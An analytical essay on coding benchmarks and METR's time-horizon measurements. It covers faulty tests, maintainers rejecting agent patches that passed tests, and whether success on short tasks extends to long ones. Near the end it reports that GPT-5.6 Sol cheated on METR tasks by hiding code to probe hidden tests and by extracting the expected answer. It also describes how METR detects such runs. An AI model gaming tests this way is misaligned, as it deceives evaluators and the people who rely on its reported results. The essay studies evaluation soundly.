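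But faulty tests weaken the evidence from failure too, because they make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 21.7 of the 45 tasks on average, just short of the 22.5 needed. If two of the 45 are impossible, the model solved more than half of the other 43. Two out of 45 is 4%, which is below the lowest estimate of the benchmark's error rate. Exposure to the tasks in training makes a model look more capable, which in a safety test at least leads to more caution. The narrow miss had little practical effect because Anthropic already had the safeguards for a higher threshold in place.

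Later models passed by a clear margin in Vals AI's runs. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 29 of the 45 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 33 and Claude Opus 5 solved 41. Vals AI uses a different scaffold from Anthropic, but it scored Claude Opus 4.5 lower than Anthropic did (17 against 21), so the later models would probably have passed Anthropic's own test too. The test can't rule anything out if every new leading model passes it.

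Anthropic had already faced this problem at its next threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It had set scores on automated tasks below which it would rule this ability out, and Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached them. Anthropic said the tasks represent short pieces of a junior researcher's daily work, not the long and complex work the whole job involves. It relied partly on a survey of 18 employees who had tried the model on their own work, none of whom believed it could fully replace such a researcher.

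## Whether passing the tests means completing the task

A time horizon depends on what counts as success as well as on how long the tasks are. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent only has to pass the tests, but maintainers deciding whether to merge code also care whether it is readable and fits the rest of the project. In a study METR published in March 2026, maintainers reviewed patches that agents had written for the benchmark and rejected more than half of those that had passed the tests.

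### What tests can miss

A patch can pass the tests and still give wrong answers on inputs that the tests don't use. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examined 90 agent-written Django patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. On a stricter set of tests, 60 failed and 30 passed. When the researchers rechecked the patches with the help of language models, they judged 8 of the 60 to be correct, mostly because the stricter tests required details that the issue did not mention. They also found three wrong patches among the 30, each of which mishandles an input that no test uses. Stricter tests can therefore still miss errors, and they can reject correct code. The researchers chose the patches to include many failures, so these numbers don't show how common wrong patches are.

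Maintainers can also object to code that gives the right results. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a benchmark made by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. The task is to add a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning a program prints. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. Users see the same text as if every line had gone through the function. But if a developer later changes LOG_WARNING to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line will go there, which is a reason not to merge the patch under the benchmark's criteria.

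*SWE-Gate* (2026) turned requirements from maintainers' reviews into separate tests. Many patches that passed the ordinary tests did not meet these requirements, for example because they broke compatibility with existing code.

### How maintainers judged the agents' patches

METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of the documentation tool Sphinx and one of the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models: the older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

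Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 are apparently the failing patches that METR used to check an assumption in its main analysis, which counted every failing patch as rejected without asking a maintainer. The check covered 27 tasks, and maintainers accepted a failing patch for only one of them. That supports the assumption, but the sample is small and not random, and OpenAI's audit found many tests that can reject correct code.

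As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches without being told which they were. The projects had merged all 47 patches years earlier, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' patches passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. Maintainers thus accepted about 40% of the agents' passing patches, compared with 68% of the gold patches.

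METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the control. With 47 patches, a 95% interval for the true acceptance rate of gold patches runs from about 55% to 81%. Repeating the adjustment with those two values gives gaps of 16 and 30 points, so a gap remains, but its size is less certain than the standard error suggests.

Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept bad patches, and that they wrongly reject good ones equally often whether a human or an agent wrote them. Maintainers may have recognised some gold patches, which were already part of their projects. This would have raised the gold patches' acceptance rate and made the agents look worse by comparison.

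The maintainers also rated each patch's progress towards being ready to merge. They rated about 85% of the gold patches at 80% or more, which suggests that many of their rejections of human code were over minor issues. When METR counted any passing patch rated above 80% as a success, the agents' unadjusted success rate was still 23.8 points below their test score, so minor issues can't explain the whole gap.

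### Why maintainers rejected patches

Maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not correctly fix the issue, it broke other code, or it had quality problems, such as wordy code or ignoring the project's conventions. METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

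Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches that passed the tests varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not fix the issue. With Claude Opus 4, more patches passed the tests but failed only on quality, so acceptance hardly rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 passed almost as many tests as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was considerably lower than that of the Anthropic models.

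The maintainers also had instructions to ignore missing tests, because nobody had properly asked the agents to write any. This favoured the agents. In METR's smaller review from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs on 18 tasks, but METR's staff judged none of the 15 changes they reviewed ready to merge. Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation, and one did not correctly resolve the issue. The estimate of 26 extra minutes of human work for passing changes comes from these four. The 2025 tasks were also much larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, with solutions averaging over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample.

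### Whether the gap is growing

After adjustment, the test score rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance. METR calls this weak evidence because it is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%, and it changes with the choice of models and projects. The next table gives the adjusted figures, with standard errors in brackets.

| Patches included | Average gap (points) | Growth of the gap (points per year) |
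|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led when released | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

All three projects have a gap, but in scikit-learn it appears to have shrunk.

The gap between the test score and the maintainers' acceptance rate could grow even if passing patches had not become worse. Judging by the number of passing patches for each model, the test score rose by roughly 28 points a year. If maintainers had always accepted the same share of passing patches, about 58% after adjustment, acceptance would have risen by only 16 points a year, and the gap would have grown by 12 points a year, slightly more than METR found.

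### From 50 minutes to 8

In an appendix, METR calculated each model's 50% time horizon twice, first counting a patch as a success if it passed the tests, and then counting it only if a maintainer also accepted it. Both calculations used task lengths from the annotators' time buckets.

| Model | Horizon by tests (minutes) | Horizon by maintainers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 4 | 2 |
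| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 |

An appendix chart gives the average difference as 27.5 hours, but the horizons in the table differ by about 27 minutes on average, so the chart's unit must be wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon falls to about a sixth of its original length, a much larger drop than in its success rate, because success depends only weakly on task length. Suppose 60% of a model's patches for 30-minute tasks pass the tests and maintainers accept half of those. The success rate falls from 60% to 30%, and the odds of success fall from 1.5 to 0.43, a factor of 3.5. At a slope of 0.5, halving a task's length multiplies the odds by only e^0.5, or 1.65. Returning to the original odds therefore takes 2.5 halvings, which shortens the horizon by a factor of 2^2.5, or 5.7. That factor would be 2.4 with a slope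 of 1.0 and 18 with a slope of 0.3.

METR warns that these horizons are less stable than those from its own tasks, because the benchmark's narrow range of task lengths means the curve has to be extrapolated beyond the data. Two of the maintainer-based horizons are 2 minutes, about half the length assigned to the shortest tasks. There may be no task length at which these models succeed half the time. If maintainers accept 40% of passing patches at every task length, even a model that passes every test succeeds only 40% of the time.

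Another difficulty is that the appendix mentions no adjustment for the control in these fits. With a slope of 0.6 and the benchmark's mix of tasks, the gold patches' success rate of 68% would give the developers who wrote them a horizon of about 45 minutes, even though they had completed every task. The drop from 50 minutes to 8 therefore partly reflects how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were.

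The annotators' estimates also leave out the time spent revising code after a review, so they cover less work than the maintainers required. A time horizon based on maintainers' acceptance should include revision time.

METR asked the maintainers how long they would need to write each change properly from scratch, but published no figures from their answers. Readers could have compared those figures with the annotators' labels on up to 95 tasks. The maintainers know the code far better than the annotators did, though their answers are still estimates rather than measured times.

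The study provides even less evidence about how fast horizons grow. The 95% interval for the difference between the two doubling times runs from −158 to 2 months, which METR says is too wide to take seriously.

### One attempt without feedback

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The study compared agents' first drafts with human code that had already been through review. Human developers usually revise their code after a maintainer comments on it, but each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to a review. METR also thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the problems with quality and project conventions.

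Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a study in which Northwestern University researchers tested agents on 112 security bugs. Telling the agents how to build and test the code raised their success rate on the C and C++ bugs by 20 points.

Pull requests that agents submit to real projects do go through review, but their acceptance rates are hard to interpret. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 of these pull requests by hand and found that the outcome also depends on how the project works and how much people help. Reviewers sometimes add their own changes to the agent's code.

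Acceptance does not prove that code works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged changes in which agents had tried to make software faster. Nine of them brought no significant improvement or made the software slower.

The newest model in METR's study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Later studies have tested newer models against stricter standards, though on other tasks. The newest Claude model in the Northwestern study stopped the crash in about 90% of the bugs, but passed the tests that maintainers had written for the fix in only about 61%. For one PHP bug, an AI-style patch stopped the crash by rejecting unusual inputs, including some that PHP is supposed to accept.

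FrontierCode comes closer to METR's question. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and defined what would stop them from merging a solution. A solution with any of these faults scores zero, and the rest are scored for quality. Lu and colleagues report that in June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 34.3% on the hardest 100. Vals AI measured 88.6% for the same model on SWE-bench Verified. Much of the difference may come from harder tasks, so it does not measure the effect of the stricter standard. The agents received each project's guidelines on tests and style, so a lack of basic instructions does not explain the difference.

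Scores on FrontierCode have risen since June. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% on the hardest 100 tasks in October 2026. That score is only roughly comparable with those from June because the benchmark has been revised. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the new version gives zero to runs in which the agent looked up a solution online.

Joel Becker, who co-wrote the METR study, expects such gaps to close quickly. The Decoder reports his argument that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold shortfall does not last long. At that rate, a model's maintainer-based horizon would grow from 8 minutes to 50 in about 8 to 16 months. But the test-based horizon would also keep growing, and if both grew at the same rate, it would still be six times as long as the maintainer-based one.

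## Whether success on short tasks carries over to long ones

On this benchmark, even a patch that a maintainer would merge is usually less than an hour's work for a person. Anyone who concludes from such patches that a model can work alone for a day assumes that a day's work divides into short tasks, that a model which does short tasks reliably can do them one after another, and that the day's work requires nothing else.

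### Long tasks and hard tasks

Some long jobs divide easily. Renaming a setting in 200 files takes a person most of a day, but it consists of 200 nearly identical edits. Other jobs are long because of one hard step. An engineer may spend two days finding out why a program loses one record in a million, then change a single line. Nobody could have split that search into half-hour tasks beforehand, because the engineer didn't know what to look for. Both jobs are long, but a model's success on small bug fixes is good evidence that it can do the renaming and only weak evidence that it can do the search.

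How long a task takes people can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives the example of OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People completed about 73% of them, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%. Yet AI systems could already find information quickly in texts that would take most people days to read.

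Programming jobs show a similar mismatch when their size is measured by price. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of about 1,400 freelance jobs from Upwork, each with the price the client paid. METR found no significant correlation between o1's success and the price range of the job. This surprised METR because the jobs seem to need much the same skills as the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A client may pay more for an urgent job, so the result is weaker evidence about working time than about price.

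METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions about videos and measured each video's length by only the parts needed for the answer. Doubling that length lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the true effect could be zero. METR suspects that questions about longer videos don't take more steps to answer. If so, length makes a task harder only when it adds steps that can go wrong.

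Even on METR's own tasks, doubling the human time adds more difficulty in some ranges than in others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the successes and failures of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises fairly steadily with each doubling outside that range. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

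METR assigns 455 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks a length of either 3.9 or 30 minutes, and both lengths lie in this flat range. If the benchmark behaves like METR's tasks, a model that goes from solving tasks in the shortest bucket to solving those in the next has made little of the progress it needs for work lasting hours. The comparison is rough because difficulty does rise between the two buckets. GPT-5 solved 84% of the tasks in the shortest bucket and only 65% in the next.

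### Sixteen steps in a row

Suppose that an eight-hour job divides into sixteen half-hour steps, that the model must get every step right, and that its failures are independent. If it completes each step with probability p, it completes the job with probability p¹⁶. A 95% chance of completing each step gives a 44% chance of completing the job, and a 99% chance gives 85%.

| Success per half-hour step | 2 hours of work | 8 hours | 40 hours |
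|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 19% | 0.02% |
| 95% | 81% | 44% | 2% |
| 99% | 96% | 85% | 45% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% | 92% |

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents' results on METR's tasks roughly fit a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. In this model, the agent's success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. This amount is the half-life, and it equals the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

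Ord found that this curve fits METR's 2025 results about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. But a good fit is weak evidence of how agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the two kinds of curve on a set of mathematical programming problems and found that both rank the models similarly. It treats the resulting horizons as summaries of the results, not measurements of how models fail.

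Small differences near the top of SWE-bench Verified could matter when tasks are chained together. The seven models that score at least 95% solve an average of 95.3% of the tasks estimated at 15 minutes to an hour. Their chance of completing sixteen such tasks in a row, or about eight hours of work, depends on how many of the failures are their own, which can't be determined from the benchmark's scores. If all of them are, the chance is 46%. If faulty tests cause four fifths of the failures, the real success rate per task is about 99%, and the chance of completing all sixteen is 86%.

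### Repairing errors

An agent doesn't have to get everything right the first time if it can notice and repair its errors. Suppose it makes a mistake in 5% of steps but repairs four out of five mistakes before they do harm. Only 1% of steps then fail, and success over sixteen steps rises from 44% to 85%. Repairing half of the mistakes raises it to 67%.

Checking can also introduce errors. If the same agent spoils 1% of its correct steps while checking, its success over eight hours falls from 85% to 73%. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a review of research on autonomous AI, notes that prompting models to reconsider their answers can turn correct ones into wrong ones.

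Unrepaired errors can also make later steps more likely to fail. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments that gave models the plan and knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. For models that answered without reasoning first, earlier errors raised the error rate of later steps. When Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoned before answering, its accuracy stayed relatively stable up to turn 100. For models that don't reason first, multiplying the success rates of separate short tasks overestimates success on a long one.

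Models have become better at changing their approach when an action fails. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* sorted failed runs by cause. In 12 of its 31 failed runs, GPT-4 1106, from 2023, kept repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, from 2024. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early. The two models failed on different tasks, so the comparison is approximate.

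On SWE-bench Verified, an agent that runs its code, sees an error and fixes it before submitting gets full credit. The success rate therefore includes these repairs, but it doesn't measure whether an agent that submitted a wrong patch would notice the mistake later, when other code depends on it.

### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

If an agent's failure rate is constant, an agent that completes 80% of tasks of a certain length should complete 0.8³, or 51%, of tasks three times as long. Its 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.32). In 2025, METR found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, rather than three times. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, and Ord considered a quarter close enough to a third, given how noisy the data were.

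Part of the gap probably came from METR's fitting procedure, which included a penalty that made its curves too flat. In March 2026, METR removed the penalty and published revised horizons. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites revised horizons of about 55 and 20 minutes for the same model, a ratio of 0.36.

A gap larger than threefold means that success falls more slowly with length than a constant failure rate implies. The agent does worse than that model predicts on tasks shorter than its 50% horizon, and better on longer ones. Gus Hamilton, who analysed METR's data in early 2026, fitted a more flexible curve:

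p = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here t is the length of the task and s is a constant for each model. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and declines during a task if k is less than 1. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, with most values near 0.6. Ord gave up the assumption of a constant rate because of this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026).

The choice of curve changes what success on half-hour tasks implies about success on day-long ones. The next table extrapolates two success rates to eight-hour tasks, using METR's average slope of 0.6 for the logistic curve and a k of 0.6 for Hamilton's.

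| Success on half-hour tasks | Constant failure rate | METR's logistic curve | Hamilton's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 44% | 63% | 76% |
| 99% | 85% | 90% | 95% |

The flatter curves don't show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works through a task. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and averaging over them flattens the curve even if the failure rate never changes within a task, as Ord warned in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of 8 hours for some agent, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent's 50% horizon over all the tasks is then about 91 minutes, roughly 4.5 times its 80% horizon of about 20 minutes.

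In this example, the agent completes 25% of eight-hour tasks, nearly all of them easy ones. But a real eight-hour job may contain both easy and hard work. If it had eight easy half-hour steps and eight hard ones, the agent would have a 0.3% chance of completing it. So we can't safely assume from a flat curve that a model can chain short tasks, unless the long job is as uniform in difficulty as the tasks behind the curve.

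In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that curves like METR's can't rule out a failure rate that rises during each task. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of METR's sets of runs, the agent either always succeeded or always failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Much of the apparent chance in a success rate therefore comes from differences between tasks. If an agent fails because it can't do a certain kind of step, trying again won't help.

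Zhao used this agreement between runs to estimate how the failure rate changes during a task, and found no evidence that it declines. For five leading models in METR's older data, the estimates suggest that the rate rises. In the newer data, the result depends on whether METR measured or estimated the human times. The method can't distinguish a failure rate that rises during a task from difficulty that grows faster than human time.

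The 80% horizon is uncertain for the same reason. Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), let tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, which changed 80% horizons by about a factor of ten. Horizons at higher reliability are even more uncertain. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's, and that the data don't show which curve is right. Yet a model needs something like 99% reliability on each step to complete a full day's steps.

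### What long work adds

The third premise is that a long job contains nothing beyond its steps. But an engineer who has a day to add time zones to a booking system must find out which parts of the system use times, and decide how to divide the work, before writing any code. The system might store every time in a single standard zone and convert it for display. If the code for confirmation emails, written six hours later, assumes local time instead, both pieces can pass their own tests while customers arrive an hour late. The client may not have thought about what should happen to existing bookings, and some mistakes will appear only when the clocks change.

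A typical SWE-bench Verified task includes little of this, because someone has already found a specific problem and described it clearly, and the project's design settles most of the larger decisions. The agent still has to learn its way around the code, which took METR's contractors more than an hour on some issues. A long job has an advantage here over a series of unrelated short ones, because an agent that remembers the code has to learn it only once.

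METR tried to measure the effect of such complications by rating its longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", including unclear scoring, a changing environment, mistakes that the agent can't undo, and no easy way to check the answer. Each task got one point for every kind that applied. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length.

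The tasks averaged 3.2 messiness points, and none had more than 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If each additional point lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points, going from 3.2 to 12 would lower it by about 70 percentage points, putting most models' success rates below zero. The linear relationship can't hold that far, so METR's data don't show how models would do on very messy work.

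METR warns that the measured effect of messiness may also be too large, because its raters chose kinds of messiness that they expected to cause trouble for models at the time. It expects the ratings to work less well for much newer models.

METR's failed runs show how some of these complications affect agents. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required agents to guess a hidden function while testing as few guesses as possible. In another task, the instructions mentioned a file that explained how to use an interface, but agents typically guessed the commands and read the file only after an error. This habit wastes little time if the error appears immediately, but could waste hours if it appears only at the end of the day.

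However, on tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both messier and tidier tasks. This is good evidence that models improve on messy tasks too, at least within the limited range of messiness in METR's tasks. At that pace, an 8-point disadvantage equals about six months of progress. The disadvantage also suggests that a time horizon measured on tidy tasks overstates what a model can do on messier work of the same length.

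### How well scores have predicted horizons

The inference from short tasks to long ones doesn't need all three premises if scores on short tasks predict success on long ones in practice. In 2025, a forum commenter compared SWE-bench Verified scores with METR's 50% horizons for six models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose almost in a straight line as error rates fell, with an r² of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Halving the error rate roughly quadrupled the horizon. A score of 72.7% corresponded to a horizon of about 110 minutes, and 85% to between 6 and 6.5 hours.

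METR's comparison of six mostly older models suggests the same. The logarithms of the models' time horizons on SWE-bench Verified and on METR's own tasks are correlated, with an r² of 0.87, although a model's horizons on the two sets of tasks can differ by up to a factor of eight.

Two later models allow a rough test of the commenter's line. GPT-5 scored 69.0% in Vals AI's runs, which corresponds to a time horizon of 1.4 hours on the line, while METR's estimate is about 2.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.4%, which corresponds to about 2.5 hours. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, a METR researcher was unsure whether that model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The line was too low both times, by a factor of 1.6 for GPT-5 and between 1.4 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Vals AI's scaffold may explain some of this, because Claude Opus 4.5 did better on the long tasks in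 Anthropic's own runs.

Errors of that size are not much larger than the uncertainty in METR's horizons, which METR estimates at about a factor of two in either direction. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that these intervals are too wide to separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later and was plainly more capable. Two models measured this imprecisely can't confirm or refute the commenter's line.

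At higher scores, the line turns small differences in score into implausibly large differences in horizon. Claude Opus 5's 97.0% would give it a horizon of 145 to 195 hours, or about a month of full-time work. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only four fewer tasks, but its horizon would be around 100 hours. METR's original suite couldn't be used to check either figure, because its longest tasks take people about 30 hours. Faulty tests also distort error rates this low.

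Newer models tend to be better at everything, which makes the high r² less impressive. METR's horizons fit a straight line against release date with an r² of at least 0.96, so release date alone predicts them about as well over METR's longer series. To show that scores add information beyond release date, one would have to compare models released at about the same time and check whether those with higher scores also have longer horizons.

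### The dispute over METR's graph

Predicting METR's horizons is useful only if those horizons are informative about real work. Nathan Witkin, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR should have made its results on more realistic tasks the headline, and that its main task suite has even more serious problems. More than half of the tasks in the original graph come from that suite. In a reply to readers in Transformer, he wrote that the graph should not change anyone's views at all, because it is too noisy to show how much or how fast AI is improving at software engineering.

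One of Witkin's readers pointed to METR's July 2025 comparison, which found exponential growth on many other benchmarks. Witkin answered that those benchmarks share the weaknesses of METR's own: annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are unrealistic, and AI developers train aggressively for all of them. His criticism applies well to SWE-bench Verified, which is one of the benchmarks in that comparison.

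In its July 2025 comparison, METR says that all benchmarks are probably easier than real work in the same field, by an unknown amount. In a January 2026 note, it adds that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software. But METR also found that success rose as fast on its messier tasks as on its tidier ones, which is evidence that the trend doesn't come only from artificial tasks.

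Witkin goes too far in concluding that there has been no change. METR's horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a factor of 3,300, far more than the roughly twofold uncertainty in a single horizon. According to METR, even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still predict that in under a decade agents will be able to complete a large share of software tasks that take people days or weeks. Witkin's criticism is stronger against precise claims about recent models, which rest on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in METR's data that take people between 1 and 4 hours, the range in which leading models' horizons fell in 2025. One or two extra successes there can lengthen a horizon considerably. A reader of the post replied that the exponential trend also rests on six years of earlier data and on similar trends elsewhere,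 which is true but doesn't make a single model's horizon more precise.

### When developers train for the benchmark

A correlation among past models can stop holding when developers aim at one of the two measures. In the models behind the commenter's line, general improvements in programming probably raised both the scores and the horizons. But a developer can also raise a model's score in ways that barely improve its performance on long tasks, such as training it on many small bug fixes in Python libraries. The model may also have learned the benchmark's own solutions, as OpenAI found. If a model's score rose from 80% to 90% only because it had memorised fixes, the commenter's line would raise its predicted horizon from 3.5 hours to about 14, even though the model had become no better at long tasks.

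Training may improve models on short, automatically tested tasks first, in which case benchmark scores would overstate progress on other work. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to improve performance on them through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. A developer can let a model try a half-hour bug fix thousands of times and score every attempt automatically. A month-long project with unclear goals takes far longer to attempt, and people may have to judge the result.

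Some of what a model learns from short tasks will carry over to long ones. Practice at reading error messages and testing its own changes should help it in a longer job, so a higher score still has some value even if the model was trained for the benchmark. But how much carries over can change between generations of models, and data on six models from 2024 and 2025 isn't enough to determine how much does in current ones.

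The correlation could also persist even if both measures became worse guides to real work. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could train on similar machine-learning and cybersecurity problems, even without meaning to influence the result. If developers trained on both these problems and bug fixes, scores and horizons would keep rising together, and the commenter's line would seem to fit as well as before.

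## Evidence from tasks that take hours or days

METR's task suite is the best-known attempt to test whether models can do a day's work in software by giving them tasks that take people that long. The leading models reached the upper end of the suite in 2026. In May, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks are that long, and METR now warns that all measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

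Five tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If a model solved three of them, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. METR runs each task six times, but the repeats add little information because an agent usually gets the same result every time.

The problem had already appeared in February with Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for the model was 12 hours, twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. However, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. To place a model accurately, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the results put little upper limit on the estimate. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration may have been a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein warned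 that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original time-horizon estimates took contractors 8 hours or less. After METR enlarged the suite in January, it included 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them. METR acknowledged that even the larger suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do.

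METR relied on estimates for the other 26 tasks, so its time horizons above 8 hours depend mostly on people's judgement, as time horizons from SWE-bench Verified do at every length.

### Why few long tasks have measured times

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has assumed for skilled work, a 15-minute attempt costs less than $40, while a 40-hour attempt costs $6,000. Suppose METR wanted three successful attempts at each of 30 such tasks, and half of all attempts failed after the full 40 hours. It would need 180 attempts, costing about $1.1 million. It would also have to find 180 specialists with a free week, or ask the same people to do several tasks.

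The failed attempts cause a second problem, since METR takes the geometric mean of only the successful times. Suppose four engineers try a task. Two finish, after 6 and 10 hours, and two give up after 12. The geometric mean of the successful times is 7.7 hours. But the two who gave up would have needed more than 12 hours, so the median for all four is above 11 hours.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed attempts lengthens models' time horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

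METR's baseliners may be systematically faster or slower than the people readers have in mind. According to the same reanalysis, a gap as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but leave the growth rate the same.

If METR gave the harder tasks to its better engineers, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, which could bias the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the necessary data.

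### Three horizons for one model

Long tasks also give a model more opportunities to cheat, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

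METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs, and several people then review the suspicious ones. The result depends on how METR treats the confirmed cases.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

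The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because excluding runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks from which METR would have learned the most about the model.

Counting cheating as success is hard to defend, because a model can read the answer without doing the work. Counting it as failure makes sense to someone who wants to delegate a task, since a model that cheats hasn't delivered what they asked for. But it may understate the model's ability, because a model that found a shortcut might also have solved the task properly. Leaving the runs out makes the estimated horizon too long if the model cheats mainly on tasks it finds difficult, because the remaining tasks are then too easy.

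METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend. The model's SWE-bench Verified score implies about 18 hours, which is within the interval for the first method, but that benchmark has too few long tasks to confirm the 11.3-hour figure.

### Longer and less tidy tasks

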